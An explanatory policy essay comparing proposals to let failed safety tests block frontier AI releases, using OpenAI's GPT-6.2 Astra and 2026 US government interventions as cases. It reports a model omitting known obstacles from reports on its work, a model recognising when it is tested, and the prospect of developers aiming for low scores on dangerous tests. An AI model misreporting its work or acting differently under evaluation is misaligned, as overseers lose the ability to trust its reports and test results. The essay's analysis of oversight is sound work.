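A developer can thus release a model with extremely dangerous abilities and withhold the next one for being a little less trustworthy. This is a reasonable way to use the two kinds of test, because OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking with refusals and filters, but a filter for a model that misreports its own work is much harder to build.

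On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

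That sounds similar to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. GPT-6.2 may have it to a much smaller degree, but Jain described the standard only in general terms, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the new model met it or OpenAI lowered it. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results on the other alignment tests less convincing.

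GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement. The 2025 framework requires only security controls for such a model, though OpenAI says it increased monitoring as well.

### Promises to pause

OpenAI's decisions were voluntary, and companies can change voluntary commitments. Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped that pledge in its February 2026 policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

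OpenAI has a similar exception. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both companies have a point, because a pause by one careful developer may do little for safety if a less careful one takes the lead. But a promise with this exception is least likely to hold in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. An authority that could stop all developers at once would avoid this problem.

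### Two interventions from Washington

The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, while the American state laws rely on fines. The US federal government had no testing law to enforce in 2026, but it held back two companies' models that June.

In its first intervention, the government applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. According to Hashim, the government acted out of concern about cyber risk. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government over the bans, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Analysts at the National Security Agency, who had been testing Mythos, reportedly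 lost access to it too.

The second was the White House's delay of GPT-5.6 later that month. The White House offices for cyber security and for science and technology policy reportedly made the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

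A compute threshold didn't trigger either intervention, and no law set a standard that the models had failed. Hashim calls the arrangement a licensing regime in all but name, though he thinks it's good that the government acted. A company in this position can't know in advance which tests to run or what score would satisfy officials.

### Four proposals compared

Three proposals for federal law and one for California would give officials clearer powers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte followed with the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. California's recommendations came in November.

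| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | For the full licensing rules, very large revenue and AI spending | A reported 10^25 FLOP, perhaps with a size condition | Not settled |
| Tester | Department of Energy, with outside testers where feasible | Mainly the developer | The developer and registered independent evaluators | Independent testers, from training through to use |
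| Standard of danger | No pass mark; officials estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident | A definition of catastrophic risk, but no maximum level | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | For the state to set |
| Power to stop a model | Ban on release by developers that don't take part | Emergency shutdown; a Commerce Department official enforces the law | Order from a federal judge at the Commerce Department's request | Emergency shutdown order from the state |

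The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to a federal testing duty based on compute. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Officials would then attack the model with jailbreaks at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. But the ban on release appears to depend on whether the developer takes part in testing, not on whether its model passes. The 10^26 threshold would also miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if the company's account of their compute is right, and Congress would have to approve any change to the threshold.

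In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act as a federal version of the California and New York laws with an emergency shutdown power added. He had not yet studied the whole bill, but he noticed that it doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. It would also permanently block state laws on the subject and give enforcement to a single Under Secretary of Commerce, so nobody else could act if that person did nothing.

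Anthropic's draft also gives the main role to the Commerce Department, but a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. Evaluators who found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could do so, which would presumably rule out another intervention like the one Anthropic faced in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

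California's proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters. The governor also wants the power to limit recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Unlike training compute, this figure would reflect a company's current activity rather than its past training.

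To compare these powers, suppose the imaginary company's model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, takes over a well-defended network in three of ten attempts when it has no safeguards. The company wants to release it with filters.

None of the four proposals clearly lets a failed test block a release by itself. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company would receive a report on the risks and could then apparently release the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's revenue of $600 million might be too small for the licensing rules to apply, and a test result would not yet count as an emergency. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that harm was imminent, and the company's lawyers could argue that the network was simulated and the filters worked. California could block the release if it set a standard that the model failed and made passing it a condition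 of release, but nobody has written that standard.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a narrower law, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers. Mowshowitz supports it but points out that a company that would otherwise have to stop serving its model could afford the maximum fine, about $20 million a day. But Biometric Update expects the minimum fine, $1 million a day, to hurt even the largest developers. Over a year, that minimum would exceed half of the imaginary company's revenue, but it would be a minor expense for a company earning tens of billions. An order to stop would work better than either fine.

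### After the midterm elections

In late November, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie reported that none of the mandatory proposals in Congress had become law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in the new Congress and has promised to propose AI safety legislation there.

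California's recommendations also need legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce new bills before 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". A federal law could undo this work, since both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override at least some state rules.

### Should a failed test block release?

The main argument for a binding rule is that the developer gains from releasing a dangerous model while other people bear most of the harm. A rule that applied to every developer would also remove the excuse that a rival might not pause. The rule is most needed when the developer plans to publish the model's parameters because, as Mowshowitz notes, such a model can't have a kill switch.

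Officials are also willing to block models without a rule, as they showed in June. Such decisions can depend on personal relations. Hashim reports that President Trump said he had seen Anthropic as a national security threat until he talked to its chief executive, whom he found "nice" and "smart". A published test would give companies a more predictable standard to prepare for.

Tests can also block harmless models by mistake. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones (these figures are invented). It would block nine dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be harmless. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, about eight of the ten models that failed both would be dangerous. With error rates like these, a temporary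 block while somebody looks more closely makes more sense than a permanent ban after one bad result.

A ban based on ability alone would also have kept Astra from the people who use it to fix security flaws. A regulator would do better to ask whether the model is still dangerous with its safeguards in place. A different test should apply to models with published parameters, because users can remove the safeguards.

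A legal ban would also give developers even more reason to aim for low scores on dangerous tasks, so the deciding test would have to come from someone they don't control.

Daniel Ho of Stanford University has said that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and wants governments to collect reports of harm afterwards. Biometric Update notes that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no standing system for this. Without one, officials might never learn that a model they had cleared was dangerous.

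These objections are mostly about how to design a power to block releases rather than whether to have one. A workable version would delay release when an independent test finds a serious danger, give the developer a fixed time to show that its safeguards are adequate, and let the developer appeal to a court. The burden of proof should stay with the developer during the delay. Anthropic's draft instead makes the government prove an imminent risk. That standard suits an emergency but would rarely stop a model before anyone has used it.
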